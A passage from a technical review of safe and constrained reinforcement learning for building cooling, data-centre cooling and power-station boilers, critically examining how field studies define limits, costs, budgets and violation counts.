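The team also compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, so the team and Trane relaxed those limits. This is sensible when a written rule doesn't accurately express what the manager meant. But the old controller's actions aren't necessarily safe, and limits revised this way can end up describing existing practice.

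To prevent wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the method could not handle this rule. A chiller should be switched off only if the remaining ones can carry the load for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote a separate rule, based on engineering knowledge and past data, for how many chillers to run. BCOOLER's networks chose the other settings, so they did not control one of the decisions with the longest-lasting effects.

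### Savings on alternating days

At each site, BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They then compared the two controllers during hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences, weighting each by how common that combination of temperature and load was.

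BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The paper doesn't match the figures to the sites. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university because the paper mentions it first. Preparations for the experiments had already improved the old controller, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load, and less when the machines ran close to full capacity.

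The design is much better than comparing one summer with the next, but the two-hour gap may be too short. If BCOOLER left a building slightly warmer at the end of its day, the old controller would have to remove heat from the walls and floors the next day, possibly for longer than two hours.

The savings also cover only the chiller plant and leave out the fans inside the building, which may use more energy when warmer chilled water saves energy at the chillers. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyse a related error, in which researchers control a few rooms and ignore the heat that flows in from neighbouring rooms. In their simulated example, a new controller appears to save $1.83 in its part of a building, but it adds $1.21 to the cost of heating the rest, so the true saving is $0.62.

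### A comparable rate of violations

Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER stayed within its limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. They give an average for each limit at one of the two sites.

The comparison is useful because the old controller also broke some of the limits as written. If the team had published only BCOOLER's violations, readers couldn't have told whether the problem was the controller or the limits. If both controllers break a limit about equally often in similar weather, the limit is probably too tight or beyond what the plant can do.

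However, doing about as well as the old controller is a modest standard. Luo and colleagues infer that occupants were equally comfortable from the fact that BCOOLER stayed within the managers' limits, which is an indirect measure of comfort. An average violation rate also doesn't show how large the violations were or how long they lasted. And because the team revised some limits during the trial, the average may combine periods with different limits.

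The safety arrangements complicate the count further. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old controller automatically took over. This protects the building, but the rest of the violation then happens under the old controller. Suppose the water is 3°F too warm at the handover and takes 90 minutes to cool. If the researchers excluded the two hours after each handover from the count, all 18 readings from those 90 minutes would be missing from both controllers' records. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they did this, or how often the old controller took over.

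### When the thermometer drifts

Sensors lose their calibration over time, and their readings jump when somebody recalibrates them. The limit of 45°F applied to the main supply sensor. At one point, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so with a setpoint of 45°F the chiller produced water at 43°F according to the main sensor. BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

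Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is right, the water is at 47°F, which breaks the limit, but the violation count stays at zero. A setpoint of 45°F would have kept the water within the limit whichever sensor was right.

Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also cause problems, because a setpoint of 47°F would then produce water at 47°F, which it had not done before. BCOOLER retrained daily on all the data it had collected, so weeks of data from before the change would outweigh a single day of data from after it.

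Alternating the controllers daily reduces this problem because a slow drift affects neighbouring days about equally. But BCOOLER uses up any margin that a faulty sensor seems to show, while a controller with fixed setpoints leaves that margin unused.

### Live building control since 2022

Rawat describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers described a test in a real building. (Model predictive control plans ahead with an explicit model of the building and repeats the calculation at each step.) They judged that 71% of the 104 field papers used test methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the reliable tests in commercial buildings, energy bills fell by 13% on average, so the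 savings at the two chiller plants look plausible.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) directly compared energy use and comfort under the two approaches in an occupied house. The reinforcement learning test lasted a month.

*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) is the longest recent account. It covers predictive control without reinforcement learning, but the controller's limits caused similar trouble. The controller ran a large office building in California for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. During a wildfire, the operators closed the outside air dampers. The controller malfunctioned because it had a hard limit requiring a minimum flow of outside air and kept planning as if that air were available. The researchers added a wildfire mode that sets both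 the minimum and maximum outside air flow to zero.

Later, the compressors in one rooftop cooling unit failed completely and another unit lost half its capacity. The researchers had to enter each unit's new maximum cooling power by hand. The controller then cooled the building with outside air overnight to prepare for the next warm day. In both cases, a change in the building made a previously correct limit wrong.

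The office's controller treated room temperature as a soft limit with a penalty weight. In the summer of 2025, the researchers used a slightly lower weight than before and didn't retune it for new electricity prices. Nobody complained about comfort, but Zanetti and colleagues acknowledge that the lower weight contributed to the lower energy use, so some of that summer's apparent efficiency may have come from looser temperature control.

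In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a newer learned controller for 104 cooling units in a hotel. It has proposed chilled-water valve positions since 19 September 2026 but has not carried any of them out. They say they have not yet established its effect on comfort or energy use in a real building. They plan a trial on alternating days, as at the two chiller plants.

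Their strict limits apply only to commands. For instance, a valve may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening it fully takes at least 50 minutes, even if a room is heating up quickly. Room temperature appears only in the reward, where comfort has a weight of 0.4 and energy 0.6.

The system also takes control away from the learned policy once the measured violation rate reaches 60%. In an earlier simulation of one unit, the hotel's previous controller had comfort violations 57.4% of the time and a learned policy had them 42.3% of the time. The threshold is slightly above the previous controller's simulated rate, so the learned policy could do a little worse than that controller and still keep running the system.

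## Data-centre cooling and power-station boilers learned from operating records

At the two chiller plants, the learned controller could explore in 5% of its decisions because the building managers tolerated small violations. Operators of a data centre or a power station may tolerate no violations, because overheated servers can shut down or fail and a fault in a coal boiler can take a generating unit off the grid.

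Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) lists breaches of service requirements and unsafe temperatures as the risks of using a policy learned online, so the company trains in a simulator instead. By contrast, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues) describes how Google let a learner with little prior knowledge explore on a live server floor. If the operator forbids exploration and no accurate simulator is available, the policy must be learned from logs of past operation.

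### What the records leave out

An offline algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that nobody ever tried. Suppose a server room's log contains 10,000 decisions about fan speed, and the algorithm estimates how good each speed is over the long run:

| Fan speed | Times in the log | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

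Slower fans save energy, and the log contains no case of servers overheating at 30% fan speed, so the algorithm's value estimate for that speed is far too high, and the algorithm chooses it as a result. On a live system, the first attempt would expose the error, but nothing corrects it during offline training. The algorithm also uses the inflated value to estimate the value of earlier decisions, so the error spreads to those estimates.

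Records from a well-run plant are especially limited because a conventional controller keeps repeating the same few settings. Luo and colleagues replaced such records with data from a learned controller at the chiller plants, but researchers can't do this without permission to explore.

### Two server rooms in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained policies for two rooms of a commercial data centre that runs the servers of a large video-sharing website. Room A has 11 air-cooling units and Room B has 10. Each unit blows air past pipes of chilled water into the *cold aisles*, the corridors from which the servers draw air. The servers release their heat into separate hot aisles.

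Every five minutes, the policy receives about 80 values, including temperature and humidity in the aisles, temperatures at the server racks, the state of each cooling unit and the servers' power use. It sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, a total of 22 settings in Room A. The records covered 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000).

The cold aisles must stay at or below 25°C. There is no separate cost and no budget. The limit enters the reward as a penalty:

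**reward = constant − β₁ × sum of (fan speed)³ − β₂ × sum of ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ × sum of valve openings − β₄ × outlet penalty**

T is the reading of one cold-aisle sensor, and the second sum runs over all such sensors. The outlet penalty has the same form but uses the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit and a different limit. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed.

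With temperatures in degrees, a sensor at 20°C has a penalty of 0.007, one at 25°C has 0.69 and one at 28°C has 3.05. The penalty starts to rise before the temperature reaches the limit, and above the limit it grows almost in proportion to the excess.

Zhan and colleagues set each weight to 1 divided by the average size of its term in the records, so that all four terms matter about equally. Suppose a room has 20 cold-aisle sensors that usually read 22°C. Their penalties add up to 0.97, which gives a weight of 1.03. If one sensor then rises to its limit of 25°C, the weighted penalty grows by 0.66. Slowing every fan by 30% from its usual speed lowers the fan term by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out in the reward, although nobody explicitly chose that trade-off.

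This is the fixed penalty from the first section and has the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

### A model that has to agree with itself backwards

To make better guesses about settings absent from the records, the researchers first train a model of how heat moves through the room. It represents sensors and cooling units as points in a network and links each sensor to its neighbours and to the units that affect it. The model must also satisfy a condition inspired by *time-reversal symmetry*, the principle that many laws of physics still hold if time runs backwards. For example, a film of a swinging pendulum looks the same whether it is played forwards or backwards.

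Training applies the condition like this:

1. An encoder turns the sensor readings and settings into a more compact set of numbers.
2. One network predicts how these numbers will change over the next step.
3. Another network starts from the predicted next state and predicts the change back to the present one.
4. The two changes should cancel out. If they don't, the training penalises the square of what remains.

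If the forward network predicts a change of +0.4 and the backward one predicts −0.4, there is no penalty. If the backward one predicts −0.1 instead, the two sum to 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09.

The condition is better understood as a consistency check than as a law of physics, since hot and cold air that have mixed don't separate again. It can reveal a guess when the two networks disagree, but not when both are wrong in the same way.

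The policy then maximises three terms together:

**λ × estimated value − (chosen setting − recorded setting)² − inconsistency of the model at the chosen setting**

The middle term keeps the policy close to what the old controller did. With settings on a scale from 0 to 1, moving a fan from a recorded 0.7 to 0.6 has a penalty of 0.01, while moving it to 0.4 has one of 0.09. The last term discourages settings for which the model's forward and backward predictions conflict. Both terms would count against the untested speed of 30% in the earlier table. A larger λ gives the estimated value more influence, which makes the policy rely more heavily on guesses, but Zhan and colleagues found that raising λ within reason saved more energy.

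### Safeguards when the policy took over

The researchers compared candidate policies on recorded data and inspected the settings each one proposed before letting any of them control the room. The operator first let the policy run 4 cooling units in each room, then 6, and finally all of them. Until the last stage, the old controller ran the remaining units and could have compensated for some mistakes.

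The software discards faulty sensor data and averages the policy's last five outputs before sending a command. This prevents abrupt changes but delays the response to an emergency. If a sudden rise in server load makes the policy change its fan setting from 50% to 100%, the fan goes to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% before it reaches full speed 20 minutes later. Zhan and colleagues don't describe an automatic handover to the old controller when a limit is broken, a safeguard that the chiller plants had.

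In one reported episode, a rack's load dropped sharply and then rose again. A unit controlled by the policy adjusted promptly, while a unit under the old controller kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve.

### What counted as a violation

The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and the paper reports no violation of any safety or operational constraint. It gives a precise measure of violations only for a separate test rig, where it uses the share of time steps in which the cold-aisle temperature exceeds the limit. For the production rooms, it gives the 25°C limit and the five-minute interval between readings, but doesn't specify whether the limit applied to every sensor or only to the average of an aisle. It also doesn't list the operational constraints.

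The longest published run lasted 14 days in Room B, from 17 June to 1 July, with four of the ten units controlled by the policy and 4,032 readings per sensor. The paper shows temperatures for the two cold aisles nearest those units, and they stayed below 25°C. The old controller ran the same units for the next 14 days and also kept both aisles below 25°C.

The absence of violations shows that the learned policy could save energy without breaking the limit, which was the goal. It doesn't show that the policy was safer than the old controller, which also respected the limit. Hot-aisle temperatures stayed closer together under the policy, around 30°C, while under the old controller they clustered around 29°C and 31.5°C. A later section covers how much a count of zero violations over 2,000 hours can prove.

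### A saving of 14% to 21%, of what?

The saving refers to the energy use of the air-cooling units as a percentage of the servers' energy use:

| Units under the policy | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parts of 2 days in May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | Parts of 3 days in May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 6 days in September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 1 to 2 days in autumn | 3.4% | 4.9% |

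The largest savings, 21% in Room A and 20% in Room B, come from comparing 24 and 55 hours of full control by the policy in autumn with 14 hours of the old controller in May. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, but Zhan and colleagues also plot energy use in the hours just before and after the policy took over in autumn, when server load was steady, and it fell clearly in both rooms.

The figures leave out the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the cold water, whereas the chiller-plant study left out the fans. The omission matters because the policy slows the fans and opens the water valves slightly wider, which could move some of the work to the chillers. The researchers found no visible change in water temperature or pump speed, but they don't report the chillers' energy use. The saving is also small, at about 1% of what the servers consume.

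### Rivals on a test rig

Since the operator would not allow unproven methods to be tested on its servers, the researchers built a rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three loads, with a decision every two minutes. One of the competing methods used the reachability idea from the emergency-steering study to look for the largest safe region in the data. An earlier learning method for data centres and a general offline algorithm used less energy than the new method but often broke the limit. The new method had no violations and was the most efficient of the methods that stayed safe.

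Zhan and colleagues also tested the policy with the weight on the temperature penalty multiplied by 5 and by 10. Every version stayed within the limit, and energy use hardly changed. At high load, the version with the heaviest penalty used the least energy. They conclude that their reward needs little tuning. But the penalty may have had little effect, and the policy may have stayed safe mainly because it kept close to recorded settings, most of which were safe. If so, the protection would be weakest in conditions that the log doesn't cover.

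### One hot rack in a cool room

An average temperature can stay within its limit while a rack overheats. Take a room with two racks and a limit of 25°C:

| | Rack A | Rack B | Average | Racks above 25°C | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even cooling | 24°C | 24°C | 24°C | 0 | 0.63 |
| Uneven cooling | 20°C | 28°C | 24°C | 1 | 3.06 |

A cost based on the average is zero in both cases, so it doesn't train a policy to send more air to Rack B. Larger rooms make this worse. With 19 racks at 24°C and one at 35°C, the average is only 24.6°C.

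The last column uses the penalty from the Chinese data centre. Because this penalty applies to each sensor separately, it is nearly five times as high when the cooling is uneven. That assumes the reward used temperatures in degrees. The researchers rescaled all temperatures before training, so that 1°C became 0 and 40°C became 1, and the paper doesn't make clear which values the reward used. With rescaled values, the two sums would be 1.361 and 1.363. The penalty would then be almost a straight line, and a cool rack would offset a hot one, as in an average.

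According to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), most learning-based work either controls the building's cooling as a whole or treats the data centre as a single thermal zone. Many studies therefore can't detect a hot rack. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, credit a 2023 method with measuring compliance at each rack instead of assuming a uniform temperature. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (2026) sets a separate limit on each rack's inlet air temperature.

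Even when temperatures are measured for individual servers, averaging the results can hide violations concentrated in a few of them. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and measures how much of the time each group of servers stays between 20°C and 40°C. In a test with 15 groups, the best learned controller averaged 95.6%, compared with 76.9% for a controller based on industry rules. The learned controller's average would be the same if one group were outside the range 66% of the time and the others never were. The real distribution was probably less extreme, but the paper reports that one group sometimes ran too hot because the policy gave it too little coolant.

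Their results also show that setting a limit for each group helps little unless each group can be cooled separately. A learned controller that could set only the coolant temperature and flow for a whole cabinet kept the groups in range 64.9% of the time, less often than the rule-based controller did. With a valve for each group, this rose to 77.1%.

The study also uses language models to explain the controller's actions to operators. In one published example, the three groups are at about 42°C, 41°C and 38°C (converted from readings that appear to be in kelvin), and the explanation describes these temperatures as tolerable while the coolant setpoint goes up to 41°C. An operator who trusted the explanation would miss that two groups violate the study's own 40°C limit and that coolant at 41°C can't bring them back below it.

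Evidence from real equipment remains scarce. Of 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues examined, 18 used only simulation and 5 used real infrastructure. The counts are rough because one person classified the papers from their abstracts.

### DeepThermal and four coal-fired power stations

An earlier system does have a separate cost and a budget, but leaves the final decision to people. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy for coal-fired boilers, deployed at four power stations in China. The policy learned from one to two years of records, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds, and recommends 30 to 50 settings, such as air-valve positions. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and the reduction of nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, at 0.2.

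The costs cover failures to meet the required power output and violations of the limits on pressure and temperature. Pressure inside the furnace, for instance, must stay below that of the surrounding air. Experts choose the weights used to add the costs together, and a Lagrangian method keeps the expected discounted total of this combined cost within a budget. A policy can therefore compensate for worse pressure with better temperatures. The method also adjusts the weight it places on the combined cost using estimated costs, not costs measured on the boiler. If the estimates are too low, this weight falls even though the policy is unsafe.

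The algorithm trains on real records and on steps from a simulator that it has learned from the same records. Two checks limit how far it trusts the simulator:

1. It adds small random errors to the simulator's input. If the prediction then varies a lot, the algorithm discards the step.
2. Another network estimates how common such a combination of state and action is in the records. If it is too rare, the algorithm keeps the step but reduces its reward, dividing it by 1 + κ × shortfall.

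With κ = 5, the value used in benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The reduction steers the policy towards familiar situations without forbidding new ones. It applies only to the reward, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action is safe, the action's cost stays at zero.

At the power stations, a screen displays the recommended settings and highlights those that differ most from the current ones. Operators make the changes themselves, so they can ignore a recommendation that looks dangerous. In six published tests at two of the stations, efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, with the largest gain taking it from 93.34% to 93.99%. According to the paper, a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

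The tests mostly lasted 60 to 90 minutes and compared the highest efficiency reached with the starting efficiency. They had no control period, so part of the gain may come from normal fluctuation or from operators paying closer attention.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues state that the system operated safely at all four stations, but they do not publish a violation count, the costs from the boilers or the budget value. Their only published test of the constraint uses a simulated running robot with a limit on joint force. The robot stayed within all three budgets they tried.

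## How the cases turn a limit into a cost and a budget

The eight main cases start from familiar engineering limits, such as a voltage band or a maximum temperature, but turn them into costs and budgets in very different ways.

| Case | Limit on | Form of cost | Form of constraint | Enforcement | Place of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | Collisions, leaving the road | Indicator, 2 per event at each step | Expected-cost budget, value not given | Five constrained algorithms | Simulator |
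| Emergency steering | Hitting an obstacle, skidding | Surrogate, from 0 to 1 | Expected-cost budget of 1.0, discounted | Lagrangian method | Simulator, with a cost learned from recorded drives |
| Highway driving | Distance to other cars | None; the reward drops to zero | Every-step rule | Gate that rejects actions | Simulator |
| Distribution grid | Voltage | Magnitude, summed over buses | Average cost, plus a check of each action in training | Lagrangian method and corrections | Simulator |
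| Transmission grid | Line loads, reserve | Magnitude, two costs in MW | Expected-cost budget of zero for each | Lagrangian method | Simulator |
| Energy hub | Heat balance | None; rejected actions lower the reward | Every-step limit with a tolerance | Fallback rule or nearest allowed action | Simulator |
| Chiller plants | 59 limits on commands, 24 on readings | None | Every-step limit on predicted readings | Filter over candidate actions | Live plants |
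| Data-centre cooling | Cold-aisle temperature | Magnitude penalty inside the reward | None beyond the penalty | Fixed weights, closeness to recorded settings | Operating records |

Only four of the eight have a separate cost. A designer who wants one has to decide first what belongs in it.

### What goes into the cost and what stays in the reward

A useful test for whether an event belongs in the cost is whether a gain in reward could ever make up for it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya leave distance from the lane centre in the reward, because a faster trip can make up for driving slightly off-centre, and put collisions and road departures in the cost.

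Jiang and colleagues instead use a cost that covers the obstacle and the stability of the chassis. Leaving the road only brings a fixed penalty in the reward. The few failures in their simulations were of kinds that this cost doesn't cover.

Yan and colleagues include safety in the reward instead of using a separate cost. The reward is zero whenever the car is too close to another. A car that is slightly too close therefore gets the same reward at that moment as one that is about to crash, so the gate has to provide most of the protection.

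*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses warning signs from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to give a driving policy extra reward in MetaDrive. The model's score does not count toward the cost. The study also excludes the extra reward when comparing driving performance, because a policy could otherwise appear to drive better just by collecting more of it.

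### One cost or several

In one *PowerZooJax* task, a policy runs a data centre's power supply, cooling and computing jobs. Energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions are combined in one reward, but power imbalance, overheated servers and unfinished work each have a separate cost. Adding these three costs together would let a policy make up for overheated servers by finishing more jobs.

Giving the graver event a larger weight helps less than one might expect. Suppose a designer tolerates one collision per 100 episodes and an average of 5 steps off the road per episode. With two costs, the budgets are simply 0.01 and 5. With a single sum, the budget has to leave room for both, so it is 0.01 × the collision weight + 5. A policy can then spend the whole budget on either kind of event:

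| Weight of a collision | Budget | Collisions per 100 episodes, if the car never leaves the road | Steps off the road per episode, if it never crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.01 | 501 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 105 | 1.05 | 105 |

A weight of 500 is the best compromise, but it still allows twice the tolerated level of either event. A weight of 10,000 protects people but lets the car spend 105 steps on the verge.

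Using a separate cost for each limit has drawbacks too. The algorithm has to estimate each cost and adjust a weight for it, which becomes unwieldy with the 24 limits on readings at the chiller plants. There may also be no policy that meets every budget.

Another option is to merge the limits by taking the worst one. Jiang and colleagues first divide the obstacle margin and the stability margin by constants, so that both have a similar range, and then combine them:

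**h = (1/κ) × ln(exp(κ × obstacle margin) + exp(κ × stability margin))**

The merged value h is close to the larger of the two margins, so high stability can't offset being too close to the obstacle. It is also slightly conservative. With κ = 10 and both margins at −0.05, the state is safe, but h is about +0.02, so the state counts as unsafe. Because h does not show which limit the car broke, a designer who uses it should also record both margins.

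### Counting, measuring or warning

An indicator cost suits a limit for which any violation matters. It needs no choice of units, and its average is the frequency of violations, which makes it easy to explain to a regulator. But, as in the five-bus example, making a violation smaller without eliminating it does not lower the cost.

A magnitude cost does give that credit. Jiang and colleagues prefer it because the network that predicts future costs can then distinguish slight breaches from severe ones. But the average doesn't distinguish frequent small breaches from rare large ones. An average overload of 1 MW a day could mean 1 MW every day or 100 MW on one day in 100, and only the larger overload is likely to start a cascade. Squaring the overload before averaging gives 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

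A magnitude cost also must not fall below zero. If the cost is the temperature minus 25°C, nine readings at 23°C and one at 35°C add up to −18 + 10 = −8, which looks safer than ten readings at exactly 25°C. If each reading's cost is floored at zero, the total is 10. Wachi and colleagues assume that costs are never negative and say that their theoretical results depend on this assumption.

If the limit changes, the cost at each step should measure the excess over the limit in force at that step. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes along the road.

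Surrogate costs count warning signs of harms that are too rare or too serious to learn from directly. Their budgets limit the number of warnings, so the designer needs to know how often a warning leads to harm. If one in 50 steps with a short time to collision ends in a crash, a budget of 0.5 such steps per episode allows one crash per 100 episodes. Training can change that ratio, because a policy may learn to avoid the harmless warnings and keep the dangerous ones. The designer therefore has to measure the ratio again on the finished policy.

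For most physical limits, the best default seems to be to train with a magnitude cost and test with an indicator. The algorithm then gets a graded signal during training, and the test still counts every breach, as on the transmission grid.

### From a tolerated violation rate to a budget

In the replayed-traffic study, each step with a collision costs 2. If an episode contains at most one collision and it lasts one step, a budget of 1 permits a collision in half of all episodes. A designer who tolerates collisions in 1% of episodes needs a much smaller budget:

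**budget = tolerated share of episodes × cost of one violating step = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02**

This follows from the inequality in the first section, as long as there is no discounting.

The budget is stricter than necessary when violations last longer than one step. If every road departure lasts ten steps, each has a total cost of 20, and a budget of 0.02 allows a departure in only 0.1% of episodes. Raising the budget to 0.2 would allow the intended 1%, but also one-step departures in 10% of episodes.

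A designer can avoid this problem by assigning a cost only to the first violating step in each episode. The average cost divided by 2 is then exactly the share of episodes with a violation. But after a car leaves the road, the cost no longer discourages it from staying off, so the episode should end there or the reward should encourage recovery. If the episode continues, the policy's input also needs to include whether the cost has already been incurred.

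Tolerated rates are often stated per kilometre or per year. Suppose the designer tolerates one collision per 10,000 km and an episode covers 130 metres, the average Waymo route in the replayed-traffic study. That is one collision in about 77,000 episodes. With a cost of 2 per collision, the budget per episode is 2 / 77,000 = 0.000026.

This budget is correct but almost useless for training. If the algorithm updates its Lagrangian weight after every 100 episodes, nearly all batches contain no collision. One collision raises a batch's average cost to 0.02, about 770 times the budget, and the weight then takes about 770 collision-free batches to return to its earlier value. A surrogate cost with a larger budget is measurable during training, and the designer can check the collision rate separately.

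### What discounting does to a budget

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost at step 200 is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, so a collision there adds 0.27 to the discounted cost instead of the 2 it would add at the start. A policy that crashed at step 200 of every episode would therefore meet a budget of 1.

To guarantee the tolerated rate, the designer has to assume that every violation happens at the last step. For 200-step episodes, this reduces the budget from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.13 = 0.0027. That is very strict for early collisions, since it allows one at the first step in only 0.13% of episodes. For 1,000-step episodes, the budget falls below one millionth.

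A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. With a factor of 0.999, a violation at step 200 has 82% of its full weight and one at step 1,000 has 37%. A simpler method is to compare the undiscounted sum of costs with the budget, as Ray and colleagues did in Safety Gym. However, sums over many steps vary more from episode to episode, so the algorithm needs more data to estimate them.

Anyone comparing budgets between studies should check the discount factor and episode length as well as the number.

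### Why a budget of zero causes trouble

Zero seems the obvious budget for a collision, but it means that the Lagrangian weight can never fall, as in the transmission case.

Random exploration during training causes some violations even when the policy is cautious. Suppose their average cost is 0.2 per episode and the step size is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.002 to the weight, which rises by 20 over 10,000 updates. At a weight of 20, making a collision one percentage point less likely is worth 0.4 units of reward. The weight keeps growing even when more caution brings little benefit, and standing still may eventually become the best policy.

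A large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated cost, so noise can make the policy swing back and forth. The usual proofs that the weight stays bounded assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, trace the oscillations of Lagrangian methods to a weight that responds only after a violation. They replace it with a penalty that grows as the average cost approaches the budget. Its effective weight is:

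**1 / (τ × remaining budget), up to a maximum of τ**

With a budget of 25 and τ = 10, the weight is 0.01 at an average cost of 15, 0.1 at 24 and 1 at 24.9. It reaches 10 at 24.99 and stays there at higher costs. The method also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, and the paper reports fewer violations and more stable training.

Their comparison is a little unfair to the Lagrangian method because it shows that method's penalty as zero whenever the policy is within its budget. In practice, a weight that built up earlier takes time to fall. Their own penalty also doesn't help when the budget is zero. No budget ever remains, so the weight is always at its maximum and the method becomes a fixed penalty of 10. A small positive budget derived from a tolerated rate is usually better, with a safety filter if the limit must hold at every step.

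### Limits relative to a trusted controller

Sometimes nobody can say what rate is tolerable, but there is already a controller that people trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use that controller's cost as the limit. At every step of every episode, the learner must satisfy:

**its cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's cost so far + b × number of steps so far**

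Suppose the cost is the number of degrees above 25°C at each five-minute reading, with λ = 0.25 and b = 0.1. If the trusted controller would have accumulated a cost of 4 after 20 steps, the learner is allowed a total cost of up to 1.25 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the trusted controller would have kept the room at or below 25°C throughout, the learner is allowed only 2.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe what the trusted controller would have done over the same period, because the learner's actions have already changed the temperature. The method gets around this in three steps:

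1. It calculates what the trusted controller would do in the current state.
2. It calculates how much extra cost a departure from that action could cause, now and later.
3. It limits the departure so that the possible extra cost stays within the remaining allowance.

For example, suppose that opening a valve fully instead of leaving it shut could add at most 4 to the total cost. If the allowance is 0.8, the learner may move the valve by up to 20% of its range from the trusted setting. As earlier departures use up the allowance, the learner has to stay closer to the trusted controller.

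Earlier research had shown that such a guarantee cannot hold at every step without further knowledge of the system. Yang and colleagues therefore assume known bounds on how quickly costs and future states change with the state or action. They also assume that small disturbances have limited effects under the trusted controller. In a real server room, an engineer would have to estimate these bounds. If the estimates are too low, the guarantee fails, and if they are too high, the learner can hardly try anything new.

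The allowance can also accumulate. After a day of 288 readings with no excess, b alone allows a cost of 28.8, enough for nine readings in a row at 3°C above the limit. The constraint holds at every step but applies to the running total, so it doesn't replace a limit on temperature. The tests involved scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions, where a running total of delays makes more sense.

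A relative limit is useful when an absolute one may be impossible to meet. On the simulated transmission grid, lines were overloaded at times even with every generator on, so a designer could require a policy to do no worse than keeping every generator on. The hotel cooling system's rule for ending learned control is a simpler relative limit. Its threshold was 60%, compared with a simulated 57.4% for the previous controller, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.045 with b = 0. A relative limit like this one also allows the faults of the controller it is based on.

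### Checking a cost before training

The easiest check is to apply the cost function to recordings of people or controllers already doing the job. In the replayed-traffic study, a designer who had chosen a budget of 0.02 would learn that the original drivers exceeded it. Only about 20 of the 1,000 Waymo recordings include a road departure, so someone could watch each of those and decide whether the driver, the map or the cost function is at fault.

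Recorded driving can reveal faults in other measures too. The replayed cars reached their destinations in 100% of Waymo scenarios but completed only 82% of the route on average. Route completion compares the distance driven with the length of the recording, so a replay should score 100%. Keswani and Bhattacharyya treat the recorded scores as an upper bound for learned policies, but several policies on nuPlan completed more of the route than the recorded cars did.

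The next check is to look for policies that satisfy the cost and defeat its purpose. A designer can write some of these by hand in an afternoon:

- A car that never moves has no collisions unless another car hits it.
- A grid controller that disconnects overloaded lines has no overloads on them.
- A battery that stays idle never breaks a charging rule.
- A charging controller that never charges any cars never overloads the transformer.

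If such a policy meets the budget, the reward has to make it unattractive or the cost needs another term. The cost should also be higher for behaviour that is clearly worse. In the replayed-traffic study, however, a second on a grass verge has a higher cost than a one-step collision with a pedestrian.

Finally, the designer should compare the cost's possible range with the threshold. In the study of grid switching with a language model, this comparison would have shown that the penalty threshold was unreachable.

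### Learning the limits from demonstrations

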